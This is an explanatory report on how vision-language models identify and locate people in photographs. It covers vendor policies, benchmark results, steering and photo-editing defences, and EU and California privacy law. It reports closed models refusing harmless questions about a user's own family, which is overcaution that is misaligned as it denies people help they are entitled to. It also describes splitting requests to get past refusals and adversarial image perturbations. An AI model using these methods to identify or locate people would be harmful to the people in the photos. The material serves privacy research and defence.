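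The current rule is broader. In *Vision*, a guide for developers, Anthropic prohibits using Claude to name people in pictures and warns that the model will refuse such requests. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 among the models the guide covers. The rule doesn't mention faces, so read literally it also forbids using a badge to name someone. Anthropic used almost the same words in 2025, when it explained that by "identify" it meant "name".

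Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, doesn't include the face-blindness instruction. In this newer prompt, Anthropic tells Claude not to use a name "the person has not given", even one it could infer from an email address or username. This seems to be mainly about guessing the user's own name. The prompt also mentions an "image_reminder" that Anthropic may send during a conversation, but doesn't give its wording, so there may be further instructions about pictures. Willison (2026) notes that the published prompts cover the Claude website and mobile apps but not Claude Cowork or Claude Code.

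Amazon's rule is similar but slightly wider. According to Amazon's *Image understanding limitations*, its Nova models refuse to identify or name individuals in images, documents or videos.

### ChatGPT, Gemini and public figures

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, opens with general commitments to safeguard individuals' privacy and to rule out using its models for mass surveillance. These commitments don't mention photographs, so a user can't learn from them whether ChatGPT will name a senator or a neighbour in a picture. OpenAI also warns that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

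The models' behaviour has differed more clearly than these documents suggest. In July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5-VL all named Barack Obama from a campaign photograph. GPT-4.1 refused, and Claude Sonnet 4 described the scene without naming him. Both named him when given different instructions, so they had evidently been able to recognise him the first time.

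None of the six models named a technology blogger whose photograph is easy to find online. Gemini answered that the picture showed no notable people. Google may allow it to name only public figures, or it may not have learned the blogger's face.

Some of the wrong names seemed to come from context. In a picture of Mark Zuckerberg with his wife, Priscilla Chan, Mistral misidentified Chan as Sheryl Sandberg, his former colleague. For a poster of a new *Fantastic Four* film, Llama mostly listed actors from an earlier one. Claude named the film but declined to name its cast. Four pictures are too few to estimate error rates, and all six models are now old, but these errors show that a model that is free to name people can misname them.

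### Badges, team shirts and banners

A person in a picture can be identified from many things besides their face. If a photograph shows a footballer in a local club's shirt with a number on the back, a model can identify the club from its crest. If the club's website lists its players by number, the footballer can then be named without any analysis of their face.

The table shows how two simplified rules, read literally, apply to clues of this kind. The first forbids only face recognition, and the second forbids naming people by any means.

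| Clue | Only face recognition forbidden | Naming people forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Name tag | May read out the name | May not give the name |
| Numbered team shirt | May name the club and the player | May name the club only |
| School uniform | May name the school | May name the school |
| Event banner | May name the event and a listed speaker | May name the event only |

The second rule closes some gaps but still allows a model to name a school or an employer. This is a serious weakness when somebody already knows the person's name. For example, a violent former partner who has a recent photograph of a child could find the child from the school's name alone.

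A rule against naming people can also forbid harmless answers, such as the name on a photographed business card or in the caption under a newspaper picture. Taken literally, Amazon's rule would even stop a model from giving the names in a document. The companies presumably don't intend this, but they don't specify the exceptions in their short statements.

Neither Anthropic's guide nor its September prompt restricts naming a brand or organisation from its logo. The prompt restricts drawing logos, mascots and product designs, apparently for copyright reasons, but explicitly allows Claude to describe or analyse protected works in words.

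When a user asks for a drawing, Anthropic tells Claude to judge the request by what the finished picture "would add up to". A request for a very fast blue hedgehog counts as a request for the video-game character Sonic, even if the user never mentions the name. Anthropic could apply the same test to privacy, because a club, a shirt number and a list of players together reveal a person's name, although each answer looks harmless on its own.

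Such a rule would work only if the model recognised what the clues meant. OpenAI had this problem with hate symbols in 2023. GPT-4V usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but could fail to refuse when the user gave a less familiar name or a symbol. A model might similarly be careful with a famous school's crest but treat a village school's crest as decoration, even though it could still find the school through an image search.

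Usage policies cover some of what the models' own rules leave out. In July 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies prohibited users from compromising other people's privacy, which would include using a logo to track someone down. But these policies govern the user's conduct, and the company may not discover a violation until after the model has answered.

### What blanket refusals cost

Many requests about people in pictures wouldn't reveal anything the user doesn't already know. In *MMPB*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could help with a user's own family, pets and belongings. They gave the models a placeholder name for each person, animal or object, along with reference pictures or a short description. They then asked questions such as whether that person, animal or object appeared in a new picture, or which of several activities the person would enjoy.

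The test covered 23 models, including the closed models GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which outsiders can use but not download. The table shows average accuracy when the questions came immediately after the introduction.

| Type of question | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| People's preferences | 52.8% | 37.0% |
| Recognising people | 74.3% | 68.9% |
| Recognising animals | 69.2% | 73.4% |
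| Recognising objects | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| Recognising characters | 67.3% | 65.3% |

The closed models did better on animals and objects but worse on people, probably in large part because of refusals. Up to 2,237 of the 7,501 questions about people (about 30%) got evasive answers such as "I'm sorry" or "Unknown". Every closed model except Gemini gave such answers, as did one open model, InternVL2.5-78B.

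After ten turns of unrelated conversation, the closed models trailed the open ones in every category, including animals and objects, so refusals to name people don't fully explain the gap. The count of evasive answers is approximate because Kim and colleagues searched for stock phrases. This method missed cases where Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided the question by describing the picture, and it may have counted some honest answers of "Unknown" as evasive.

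The drawback of these rules is clearest in the questions about preferences. The user has already told the model what a relative likes and wants a gift idea or a plan for the afternoon, and answering wouldn't identify anyone. Recognising a person is harder to permit safely, because a model that can find someone's sister in a holiday photograph can also compare a stranger on the street with a picture from a dating site. This is why OpenAI's 2023 rule covered comparisons between two pictures as well as names.

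### Controlling the precision of a location

A model doesn't have to choose between giving an exact address and refusing to answer. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, tried to make models answer only as precisely as each picture warranted. They used 1,198 pictures from Yang's benchmark on location disclosure, which people had labelled with one of three levels:

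| Level | Appropriate answer | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| A | No location, or something vaguer than a country | 485 |
| B | Country or city | 240 |
| C | A named site, address or coordinates | 473 |

A private home might be at level A and a famous landmark at level C. The method changes the model's internal state while it writes, without retraining it:

1. Before the model starts its answer, the system takes the vector **h** that represents its internal state at the end of the question.
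2. It calculates a score, *u* = (**h** − **h̄**) · **a**. Here **h̄** is the average state over a set of example pictures, and **a** is a direction along which the states for levels C, B and A tend to fall in order.
3. Two thresholds turn the score into a level. The highest scores mean A and the lowest mean C.
4. For A or C, the system adds a vector to the model's internal state as it writes each word, which pushes it towards a vaguer or a more precise answer. For B, it leaves the model alone.

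The researchers compared this steering with a written privacy instruction and with fine-tuning, which retrains the model on examples of suitable answers. The figures show how often the answer was at the right level on the 243 test pictures.

| Model | Unmodified | Privacy instruction | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.9% | 39.5% | 54.1% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47.3% | 48.8% | 58.5% | 64.2% |
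| Llama-3.2-11B | 38.7% | 35.4% | 54.3% | 60.5% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 33.0% | 37.6% | 54.1% | 48.6% |

Steering improved all four models, but they still chose the wrong level for more than 40% of the pictures. Always refusing to locate the picture would have been right about 40% of the time, because 98 of the 243 pictures were at level A, and three of the unmodified models did worse.

The privacy instruction mostly made the models vaguer. With Llama, it cut the share of answers that were too precise from 40.7% to 23.9%, but nearly doubled the share that were too vague, from 20.6% to 40.7%. Steering reduced both, to 28.0% and 17.7%. Steering also had little effect on the models' general usefulness, lowering scores by less than three percentage points in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and by 4.29 points in the other. Fine-tuning sometimes lowered scores far more. On one general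 test, the fine-tuned InstructBLIP scored 43.85%, compared with 74.95% for the steered version.

Chen and colleagues also gave the system the correct level for each picture, to see how much of the problem came from choosing the wrong one. Accuracy rose to between 65.4% and 73.9%, so the models often failed to give a suitably precise answer even when they were given the correct level.

Results were worse on the DoxBench photographs, where steering also raised accuracy, but only to between 29.7% and 44.0%. For about 64% of those pictures, the correct response was to give no location, so a model that always refused would have scored higher, though it would have been useless for the rest.

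The method requires access to a model's internal state, so only the developer could use it on a closed model. The levels depend only on the picture, so a photograph of someone in front of a landmark could get a precise answer even if a stalker was asking.

### Restricting the result or the method

The argument for restricting identification itself, rather than only face recognition, is that the person in the photograph suffers the same harm however a model identifies them. A model forbidden only from recognising faces can still name someone from a badge or a club shirt. In an informal June 2026 test of one Claude model on five photographs, the model refused less reliably when the picture contained clues besides a face.

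The case for restricting only biometric recognition starts with the fact that anyone can see clothing and signs. Unlike a face, a team shirt is something people choose to wear and can take off. A face can also link pictures of someone taken years apart in different places, which a conference banner can't do. Many innocent questions involve logos and uniforms, so a ban on interpreting them would hinder shoppers, journalists and blind people who want to know what is in front of them.

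A passer-by can see a small emblem on a lanyard without knowing what it means, which weakens the argument from visibility. A model that can interpret the emblem and search for the organisation gives that passer-by information they couldn't easily have found themselves. In DoxBench, the human volunteers precisely located far fewer photographs than the best models did.

But restricting the result is also hard, because a user can split the task into questions that each seem harmless. The user might ask which company uses a certain emblem in one conversation and where that company has offices in another. Neither question on its own is a reason to refuse, and a model that refused both would be useless for finding a job or a shop.

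A company could forbid face matching by default and allow or forbid the use of other clues depending on what the user is trying to find. The model could name the maker of a sports bag or read out a business card, but would decline to work out which school an unknown child attends. This would protect people better than a rule about faces alone, as long as the model could usually tell the two kinds of request apart. That may be difficult, because the models in the steering experiment often misjudged how much to reveal about a single picture, even without having to consider the user's motives.

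## Editing a photograph to remove the clues

A company's rules restrict only its own models, so someone who gets a refusal can take the photograph to another company's model. Editing the photograph before posting it could protect against all models. The methods below are designed to hide locations, and their developers didn't test whether models could still name brands. But the methods do remove shop signs and logos, among other clues.

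### How GeoCloak edits a scene

*GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that the clue that reveals a photograph's location is often small and easy to overlook. In the paper's example, a floor sign in Khmer script is enough to place a picture in Cambodia, and changing the sign would barely affect the rest of the picture.

The user supplies a photograph and its true location. GeoCloak then repeats these steps:

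1. A vision-language model lists the clues. It describes each one, marks its position with a box and gives it a score *s* from 0 to 1 for how precisely it identifies the place. The model then guesses the location.
2. A second model chooses what to edit, giving priority to clues with a high *s* / *r*, where *r* is the area of the box.
3. The system edits the clue. It can replace text, replace or erase an object, restyle part of the background, or add a decoy. For clues too large to edit, it can add a faint disturbance to the pixels.
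4. It compares the result with the original, and undoes the edit if the main objects have changed or CLIP's similarity score is below 0.85.
5. The first model guesses again. The system stops if the guess is in the wrong country, or after 20 rounds.

The ratio in step 2 favours small edits. A street sign that scores 0.9 and covers 1% of the picture has a ratio of 90, while a building that scores 1 and covers 40% has a ratio of 2.5.

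In a photograph from Rabat, Morocco, GeoCloak replaced a car's Moroccan licence plate with a French one, but the location guess only moved to Casablanca. Two attempts to change a shop sign failed the quality check. GeoCloak then replaced a Moroccan sofa with a European one, and the guess moved to Oran, in Algeria.

### How well it works

Wu and colleagues started with 1,779 pictures from four datasets, covering 108 countries. They left out pictures dominated by world-famous landmarks, because someone who photographs the Eiffel Tower probably wants people to know they are in Paris. That left just over 1,000. They tested five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, with two methods each, plus a small model trained to zoom in and search the web.

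On average, these 11 combinations named the right city for 41.2% of the original pictures and 9.9% of the edited ones. On a dataset that didn't come from public sources, accuracy fell from 33.9% to 6.5%, so the result doesn't depend on pictures the models might have seen in training.

Two people compared 100 edited pictures with the originals. On average, they rated overall quality 4.43 out of 5 and preservation of the main objects and meaning 4.45. The average CLIP similarity was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match, partly because GeoCloak rejects edits that score below 0.85. These measures don't count a changed shop name as a loss of meaning, although it could matter to someone looking for the shop.

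A typical picture took 8.3 minutes and cost $0.32.

### Hiding a disturbance in the picture

An adversarial perturbation changes the picture slightly, without removing the street sign, so that a model's image encoder produces misleading vectors. Developers calculate the perturbation on a model they can inspect and hope that it also works on other models.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), published a month before GeoCloak, uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator that creates pictures by removing noise in steps. The method converts the photograph into a partly noisy version of the generator's internal representation, then removes the noise. At each step, it uses GeoCLIP, a model that matches pictures with map coordinates, to measure how well the picture fits a false location. It adjusts the representation to improve the fit, while limiting changes to edges and textures.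 Editing a picture takes about two minutes on a powerful graphics card.

Wang and colleagues tested five commercial models on street views and on photographs from DoxBench, the Californian dataset. Both studies included Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the table shows how often that model's guesses were within 1 km and 25 km of the right place. The second row covers DoxBench photographs of private places with people in view.

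| Method | 1 km, before | 1 km, after | 25 km, before | 25 km, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoCloak | 16.1% | 2.8% | 55.2% | 9.8% |
| Diffusion-based disturbance | 18.2% | 3.0% | 61.1% | 46.4% |

Both methods made it hard to find the street, but the disturbance often left the city recognisable. The methods were tested on different photographs, and GeoCloak had an advantage because it checked its edits with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But GeoCloak also cut the 25 km score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it hadn't used, from 54.4% to 14.5%.

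Wang and colleagues offer an optional step that repaints houses, trees and plants for people who want to hide the region or country. On a small set of DoxBench photographs, GPT-5 still named the right country 80% of the time after this step.

The disturbance preserves the visible content better. Three expert raters gave the pictures more than 4.85 out of 5 for naturalness and for similarity to the originals. In a separate test, the disturbance lowered the accuracy of GPT-5's captions only from 10 to 9.83 out of 10.

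### New models, compressed files and human viewers

A photograph can stay online for years, so the protection also has to work against models that don't exist yet. A disturbance calculated using one model works against a new model only if the new one makes the same mistake, whereas a replaced sign gives every model the same false information.

The evidence favours replacement. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the right city for 13.8% of GeoCloak's pictures, compared with 33.2% and 37.3% for two older methods that use only disturbances. Wu and colleagues tested GeoCloak's tools separately on one dataset. Visible edits alone cut average city accuracy from 24.1% to 5.1%, while disturbances alone cut it to 15.4%. But the quality check rejected most of the disturbances, so stronger, more noticeable ones might have done better.

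Replacement is less effective when a model has been warned about false clues or trained on edited pictures. When Wu and colleagues warned the models that some clues might be false, average city accuracy on GeoCloak's pictures rose from 11.1% to 15.9%. They also trained a small Qwen model on edited pictures with their true locations, which raised its accuracy on other edited pictures from 6.4% to 11.3%, compared with 24.5% on unedited ones.

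Compression discards fine detail, so it could destroy a disturbance but should leave a replaced sign intact. Saving GeoCloak's pictures as compressed JPEG files raised city accuracy only from 11.1% to 11.5%. When Wang and colleagues shrank and compressed their pictures, the models' average error increased, so they concluded that the protection had not weakened. But the share of pictures that Claude Opus 4.5 located to within a kilometre rose from 0% to 10%. All the percentages in that test are multiples of 3.33, which suggests that it used 30 photographs rather than the 150 stated. If so, the increase was only three photographs, but locating someone that precisely could put them in danger.

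*GeoEdit* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares its own visible edits with GeoShield, one of the older disturbance methods. It reports that compression cut the median location error from 6,836 to 5,236 km for GeoShield, but only from 5,241 to 5,118 km for GeoEdit. That would support visible edits, but the figures are doubtful. In the paper's main results, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 58.8% of GeoEdit's pictures within 2,500 km of the right place, so its median error on those pictures was at most 2,500 km.

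Yan and colleagues point out that people can still read a street sign that carries a disturbance. A visible edit hides the sign from people as well as models. None of these studies reports asking people to locate the protected photographs, so it is unknown how much more a visible edit would hinder them.

A viewer might also notice the edit. *GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a different system with the same name. In that study, 20 volunteers judged 85.4% of the edited photographs natural, compared with 98.1% of the originals. Someone who knows the street would probably notice more of the edits.

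### Blurring the logo on a bakery bag

Suppose someone posts a photograph of their kitchen table after blurring the wheatsheaf logo on a bag from a small local bakery. The bag is long and narrow, with two green stripes on cream paper. Beside it are a jar of honey from a nearby farm and a council rubbish collection calendar.

The bag's shape suggests bread but not a particular bakery. The stripes are more useful because an image search might find a customer's picture of the same bag with the logo visible. If the region has 400 bakeries and one in 20 uses green stripes, 20 remain. If the calendar narrows the search to a district with a tenth of the region's bakeries, about two would be left, and the honey might show which is the right one. The bakery's address would then suggest roughly where the person lives.

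The bakery and these numbers are invented, but researchers have measured parts of the problem. The test with painted-out BMW badges showed that a model can recognise a famous brand without its logo, and Xu and colleagues measured what happens when someone hides the most revealing clue in a photograph. They tested OpenAI's o3 on 172 DoxBench photographs:

| Treatment of the main clue | Right city |
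|---|---|
| None | 28.6% |
| White patch | 25.4% |
| Blur | 24.0% |
| Full editing system | 9.4% |

The blur setting may have been too weak to hide much. The white patch is better evidence because it covered the clue completely and still made little difference. In another example, a model answered that a photograph of a shopping centre was taken in Columbus, Ohio. Removing the Tiffany & Co. shopfront, its main clue, didn't change the answer, because the model used the rest of the scene.

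Wu and colleagues' system might not edit the bakery's logo. It instructs the clue-finding model to give little weight to global brand logos because they are "easily transplanted" clues. That is sensible for Nike, whose logo appears all over the world, but a small bakery's logo can identify a neighbourhood. The model may also overlook the wheatsheaf if it hasn't learned the bakery's name. The person posting the photograph knows which bakery it is, so they can spot this clue more easily. Wu and colleagues also offer an interactive version in which users mark objects to keep, but marking objects to remove would help more here.

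### What people can do without special tools

Photograph files can contain GPS coordinates, which may give an exact location. Removing them is worthwhile, but it doesn't change the picture itself. For *What to remove from photos before posting online* (Nield, 2026), a journalist gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude a photograph of the Strand in London, and all three recognised it from the buildings and vehicles. They also named the right country for a nearly empty road in Russia, from few clues other than trees and road markings.

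These studies don't test the simplest precautions, so the following advice is based on reasoning about the clues:

- **Move or crop out the whole object.** Cropping out the bakery bag removes its shape and colours as well as its logo. Moving it before taking the picture also works when it is in the middle of the scene.
- **Put badges away.** Turning a work badge over hides the name but leaves the strap and its colours in view. A solid patch over the badge and strap is safer than a light blur, though it shows that something is hidden.
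- **Delay posts about temporary locations.** Posting holiday photographs after returning home hides where someone is now. It doesn't protect a home, school or workplace, because the person will still be there next week.
- **Look at photographs together.** When Wang and colleagues combined models' answers for sets of three photographs taken near each other, they located a third of the unprotected sets to within a kilometre.

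Asking a chatbot to locate a photograph can reveal overlooked clues, but it means sharing the photograph with the company that runs the chatbot. A wrong guess also doesn't prove the photograph is safe. GeoCloak edits a photograph for up to 20 rounds, stopping once Gemini 2.5 Pro gets the country wrong. When asked again with a simple prompt, the same model named the right country for 18% of the finished photographs, though GeoCloak may have failed to protect some of these in the first place.

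Using GeoCloak also sacrifices some privacy, because its main version sends both the photograph and its true location to Google. Users can avoid this by running it with open models on their own hardware. On one dataset, that version cut city-level accuracy from 24.1% to 7.4%, while the main version cut it to 4.0%.

### When a false clue points to someone else

GeoCloak can replace shop names and licence plates with made-up ones, which could belong to a real business or car. A stalker who believes a false shop sign might then turn up at a real shop. Wu and colleagues discuss the risk that people could use the editing tools to deceive others, but not the risk to real businesses and car owners. Xu and colleagues' system makes three versions of each photograph and chooses the one that moves the model's guess farthest, without checking whose home or business is at the guessed location.

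Disturbances can also lead to wrong addresses. With the diffusion-based disturbance, GPT-5 still gave usable locations for about 96% of the DoxBench photographs with people in view, with a median error of 54 km. But a false sign is riskier than a disturbance, because a person who checks the model's answer will see evidence for it in the picture.

Erasing clues avoids most of this risk but gives less protection. When Xu and colleagues only removed the main clue, o3 named the right city for 22.1% of the photographs, compared with 15.4% when they replaced it and 13.2% when they added a false one. In Wu and colleagues' tests, erasing an object was the most common successful edit for hiding the city, while replacing text was the most common for hiding the country. Someone who only wants to hide their city may therefore not need a false clue.

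Neutral replacements may be a good compromise. GeoEdit often replaces distinctive features with plain surfaces or generic objects. After its edits, GPT-5.1 located 5.7% of everyday photographs to within 25 km, down from 61.9%. But Yan and colleagues also describe some of the edits as deceptive, so neutral replacements may not account for the whole drop.

If a false clue is necessary, it should suggest a broad region rather than an address. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, adding a saguaro cactus to a desert scene changed the model's guess from Namibia to Arizona without pointing to anyone's home. For a car, a blank licence plate is safer than an invented number.

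## A European ruling on sensitive facts that are only inferred

In the European Union, the main law limiting what others can do with a photograph of someone once it is online is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable human being, and has stricter rules for data that reveal sensitive facts such as someone's health, religion or sexual orientation. In August 2022, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the stricter rules can apply even when a sensitive fact has to be inferred.

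### The Lithuanian declarations

The case was *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). OT was the director of a publicly funded environmental organisation in Lithuania. To prevent corruption, Lithuanian law required people in such posts to declare their private interests, including their employers, memberships, gifts worth more than €150 and transactions worth more than €3,000. They also had to name their spouse or partner and give the same kinds of information about them. The ethics commission published most of this on its website.

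In February 2018, the commission found that OT had broken the law by not filing a declaration. He asked a court in Vilnius to annul the decision, arguing partly that publishing the declaration would harm his privacy and that of the people he had to name. The Vilnius court asked the Court of Justice whether the state could require such declarations to appear online, and whether publishing them counted as processing sensitive data.

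The second question was difficult because Lithuanian law already kept openly sensitive data off the website. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but if a man's declaration names another man as his partner, readers can infer his sexual orientation.

The wording of the GDPR left it unclear whether Article 9 covers all sensitive facts that are only inferred. The article prohibits, with exceptions, processing data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, and data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. "Revealing" easily covers an inference, but "concerning" could suggest a more direct link. On that reading, Article 9 would protect an inferred religion but not an inferred sexual orientation.

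The Court rejected this distinction. It pointed out that the GDPR's definition of health data uses the word "reveal", and reasoned that excluding indirect disclosures would undermine the protection. It therefore held that publishing data "liable to disclose indirectly the sexual orientation" of a person counts as processing sensitive data.

On the first question, the Court held that Lithuania could not require online publication of the names of partners and close relatives, or of transactions over €3,000. It also said that combining the published details could give a particularly detailed picture of someone's private life.

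The formal answer to the second question covers only sexual orientation and a public authority's website, although the Vilnius court had also asked about political views and union membership. The reasoning applies much more broadly, to any data that indirectly reveal sensitive information. *Special category data by inference*, on the legal blog Inside Privacy, called this a very broad interpretation.

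### Probable and mistaken inferences

The Court applied the same reasoning to health in 2024, in a dispute between two German pharmacists. One of them sold medicines through Amazon without asking customers for explicit consent to process health data. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), a customer's name, address and order are health data because they link a person to a medicine and its uses. This applies even if the medicine is sold without a prescription or the customer is buying it for someone else.

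The Court's legal adviser in the case, Advocate General Szpunar, had proposed a narrower test. As Härting explains in *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*, Szpunar wanted courts to consider all the circumstances and ask whether the data supported a conclusion about someone's health with some certainty. People often buy medicines to keep in a cupboard or give to a relative. The Court decided that a certain degree of probability was enough, but did not give a figure.

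In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), on Meta's use of data from other websites and apps, the Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain sensitive information. This makes sense as protection, because an employer who wrongly believes that an applicant has a serious illness may still reject them.

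It is less clear what happens when an inference is very weak as well as wrong. In the invented town, a company that recorded all 87 households with a visible packet of halal chicken as Muslim would probably be processing sensitive data about every one of them, including the 57 it got wrong. A company that only stored the photographs could argue more convincingly that a packet of chicken doesn't reveal anyone's religion.

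### A medicine box and a mosque calendar

The Court does not appear to have ruled on a model that interprets objects in the background of a photograph, so the following analysis of how its rulings might apply is not settled law.

Suppose a woman posts a photograph of her kitchen under her own name, with a box of insulin on the counter. A company that builds profiles for advertisers runs the picture through a vision-language model and records that she has diabetes. The company seems to be processing health data, even if the insulin belongs to her husband. If it instead records that someone in her household has diabetes, the record may still be about identifiable people, since a household has few members.

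Suppose a calendar on the woman's fridge carries a local mosque's emblem. A model that names the mosque has identified only an organisation. If the company then adds "Muslim" to her profile, it has processed data revealing a religious belief, even if the calendar was a gift from a neighbour.

The hardest case is a company that stores millions of photographs without inferring sensitive facts from them. In the Lithuanian case, the Court considered what published data could disclose, whether or not any reader made the inference. Taken literally, that approach would make many ordinary photographs sensitive data, because homes often contain medicines, religious objects and political leaflets. *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), a paper from the data-policy centre CIPL, argues that reading the categories of sensitive data too broadly diverts limited resources from the risks that matter to people.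 A workable compromise might apply the strict rules only once a company searches for sensitive facts, records them or makes them easy to find, but the Court has not adopted that limit.

One exception to the prohibition covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". The company might argue that the woman did this by posting the picture. That argument seems weak when the cue is incidental, because someone who didn't notice the box behind her hasn't clearly chosen to disclose a diagnosis, and she can't make that choice for her husband.

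The list of sensitive data in Article 9 of the GDPR leaves out some of the most dangerous facts a photograph can reveal, such as a home address, a child's school, an employer or an income. These are ordinary personal data. A company needs a lawful reason to process them, but Article 9 applies only if they also reveal something on the list, as a job at a trade union or a home address at a hospice might.

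### Who is responsible

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. In the kitchen example, the controller is the profiling company. If that company pays an AI company to analyse the pictures under its instructions, the AI company may be only a processor, which has fewer duties. If the AI company also keeps the pictures to train its own models, it would be a controller for that use, because it made that decision itself.

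Private individuals may fall under the GDPR's household exemption, which covers "purely personal or household" activities. Someone who asks a chatbot what is in their own kitchen cupboard or sends a holiday picture to their sister is probably exempt.

Posting a picture for anyone to see is different. In 2003, the Court held that the equivalent exemption in the earlier law did not cover Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had put information about colleagues on a public web page. The page mentioned that one colleague had injured her foot, which the Court treated as health data.

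A stranger who privately uses a chatbot to find out where someone lives is a harder case. The stranger's purpose is personal in the ordinary sense, but the target is outside the household and hasn't consented. In 2014 the Court refused the exemption to a homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street, which suggests it reads "purely" strictly. Even if the stranger were exempt, the company supplying the chatbot would not be, because the exemption doesn't cover those who provide the means. Laws against stalking apply separately.

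### Companies and the people who work for them

The GDPR protects natural persons (human beings), not companies as such. If a model identifies a water company from a lanyard, the company's name is not personal data, but the statement "the woman in this kitchen works for the water company" is personal data because it is about her.

Identifying a very small firm can also identify a person. If a van carries the logo of a plumber who works alone under her own name, anyone who identifies the firm also identifies her, and its address may be her home. A bakery with 40 employees is less likely to raise that problem, although a picture of its night shift could still reveal where a particular baker works.

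The same legal test therefore applies to famous brands and private entities. A village school's crest, however little known, becomes personal data only when someone can connect it to a pupil, a teacher or another identifiable person, and the same is true of a global brand's uniform.

### Identifiable to whom?

A stranger may not be able to tell whose kitchen is in a photograph posted without a name, while the owner's sister recognises it at once. In September 2025, the Court dealt with a similar difference in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P).

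After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with names replaced by codes that only the SRB could match to people. The EU's data protection supervisor objected that the SRB had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

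The Court held that whether coded data is personal data depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned (Inside Privacy, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*). The SRB still had its own duty, because the organisation collecting the data has to inform people even if the recipient couldn't identify them (De Bandt, *The EU Court of Justice clarifies the notion of 'personal data'*).

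The ruling suggests that the same photograph can be personal data for one holder but not for another. For example, an employer could compare the lanyard in the kitchen with its staff records, while a passer-by who saved the picture might have no realistic way to identify anyone.

Vision-language models could help a passer-by identify the owner of a photographed kitchen, for example if a cheap image search can find the same kitchen in an old property advertisement. Under the GDPR, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, taking into account their cost and the technology available. The same photograph could therefore become personal data for more holders as the tools improve.

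### Plans to change the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that, under the proposal, information would not necessarily have been personal data just because somebody could use it to identify a person. The EU's data protection authorities objected, and European Data Protection Supervisor Wojciech Wiewiórowski warned that the change would "significantly narrow" the concept.

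The national governments removed the new definition from their draft in February 2026 and kept the current one when they agreed their position in the Council of the EU on October 21. They also added standards for data in which codes replace names. The European Parliament still has to settle its own position before it can negotiate a final text with the Council. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy provisions by mid-October, according to *Ranking* (2026), by the campaign group noyb. On November 17, *Digitaler Omnibus*, on the German site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR changes as planned, so the existing definition remains in force.

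The proposals on sensitive data could matter more for photographs. White reports that the Council of the EU's position would allow the use of sensitive data to train AI models, with safeguards. An earlier note from the Council's presidency suggested limiting this exception to "incidental and residual" processing. The limited exception might cover a medicine box that happens to appear in a training picture, but it would be hard to apply to a tool built to infer people's illnesses from photographs of their kitchens.

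The Council also wants to make it easier to justify using personal data for AI in general. In *AI* (2026), noyb calls this "digital expropriation" and says companies' commercial interests would usually prevail over people's privacy. White describes the same part of the text as clarifying the legal grounds while keeping safeguards.

### The ban on biometric categorisation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, a separate law, has prohibited systems that categorise individual people from their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data come from technical analysis of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face.

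The ban doesn't appear to cover inferences drawn only from objects, such as a calendar or a box of insulin, because objects are not bodily characteristics. A system that guessed someone's religion from their face would be illegal, but the ban would not apply if it used the contents of their fridge instead, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR. Health is not among the traits the ban lists. The ban depends on how a system infers something as well as on what it infers, as does a chatbot rule that covers only faces.

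A system that analysed both a face and a religious pendant would be harder to classify, because the biometric part might contribute little to the answer. The European Parliament approved amendments to the law in June. Its press release, *AI Act* (2026), describes them as maintaining the law's main provisions. The amendments added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of people.

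### California's different approach

The California Consumer Privacy Act also treats inferences as personal information when a business draws them to build a profile of someone. The Act's list of sensitive information includes religious beliefs and health. The GDPR prohibits processing sensitive data by default, while section 1798.121 of California's Civil Code gives people the right to tell a business to limit its use of sensitive information.

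That right doesn't apply to sensitive information that a business collects or processes "without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer". A photo-storage company that ignored the insulin box would therefore have a clear defence in California. In contrast, the EU Court has held that whether data are sensitive doesn't depend on a company's aim.

California's law also excludes information that a business reasonably believes the person has lawfully made available to the general public, so a kitchen photograph on a public social media account might fall outside the law, along with everything visible in it. In the EU, the same photograph remains personal data after its owner posts it, as long as someone in the household is identifiable.
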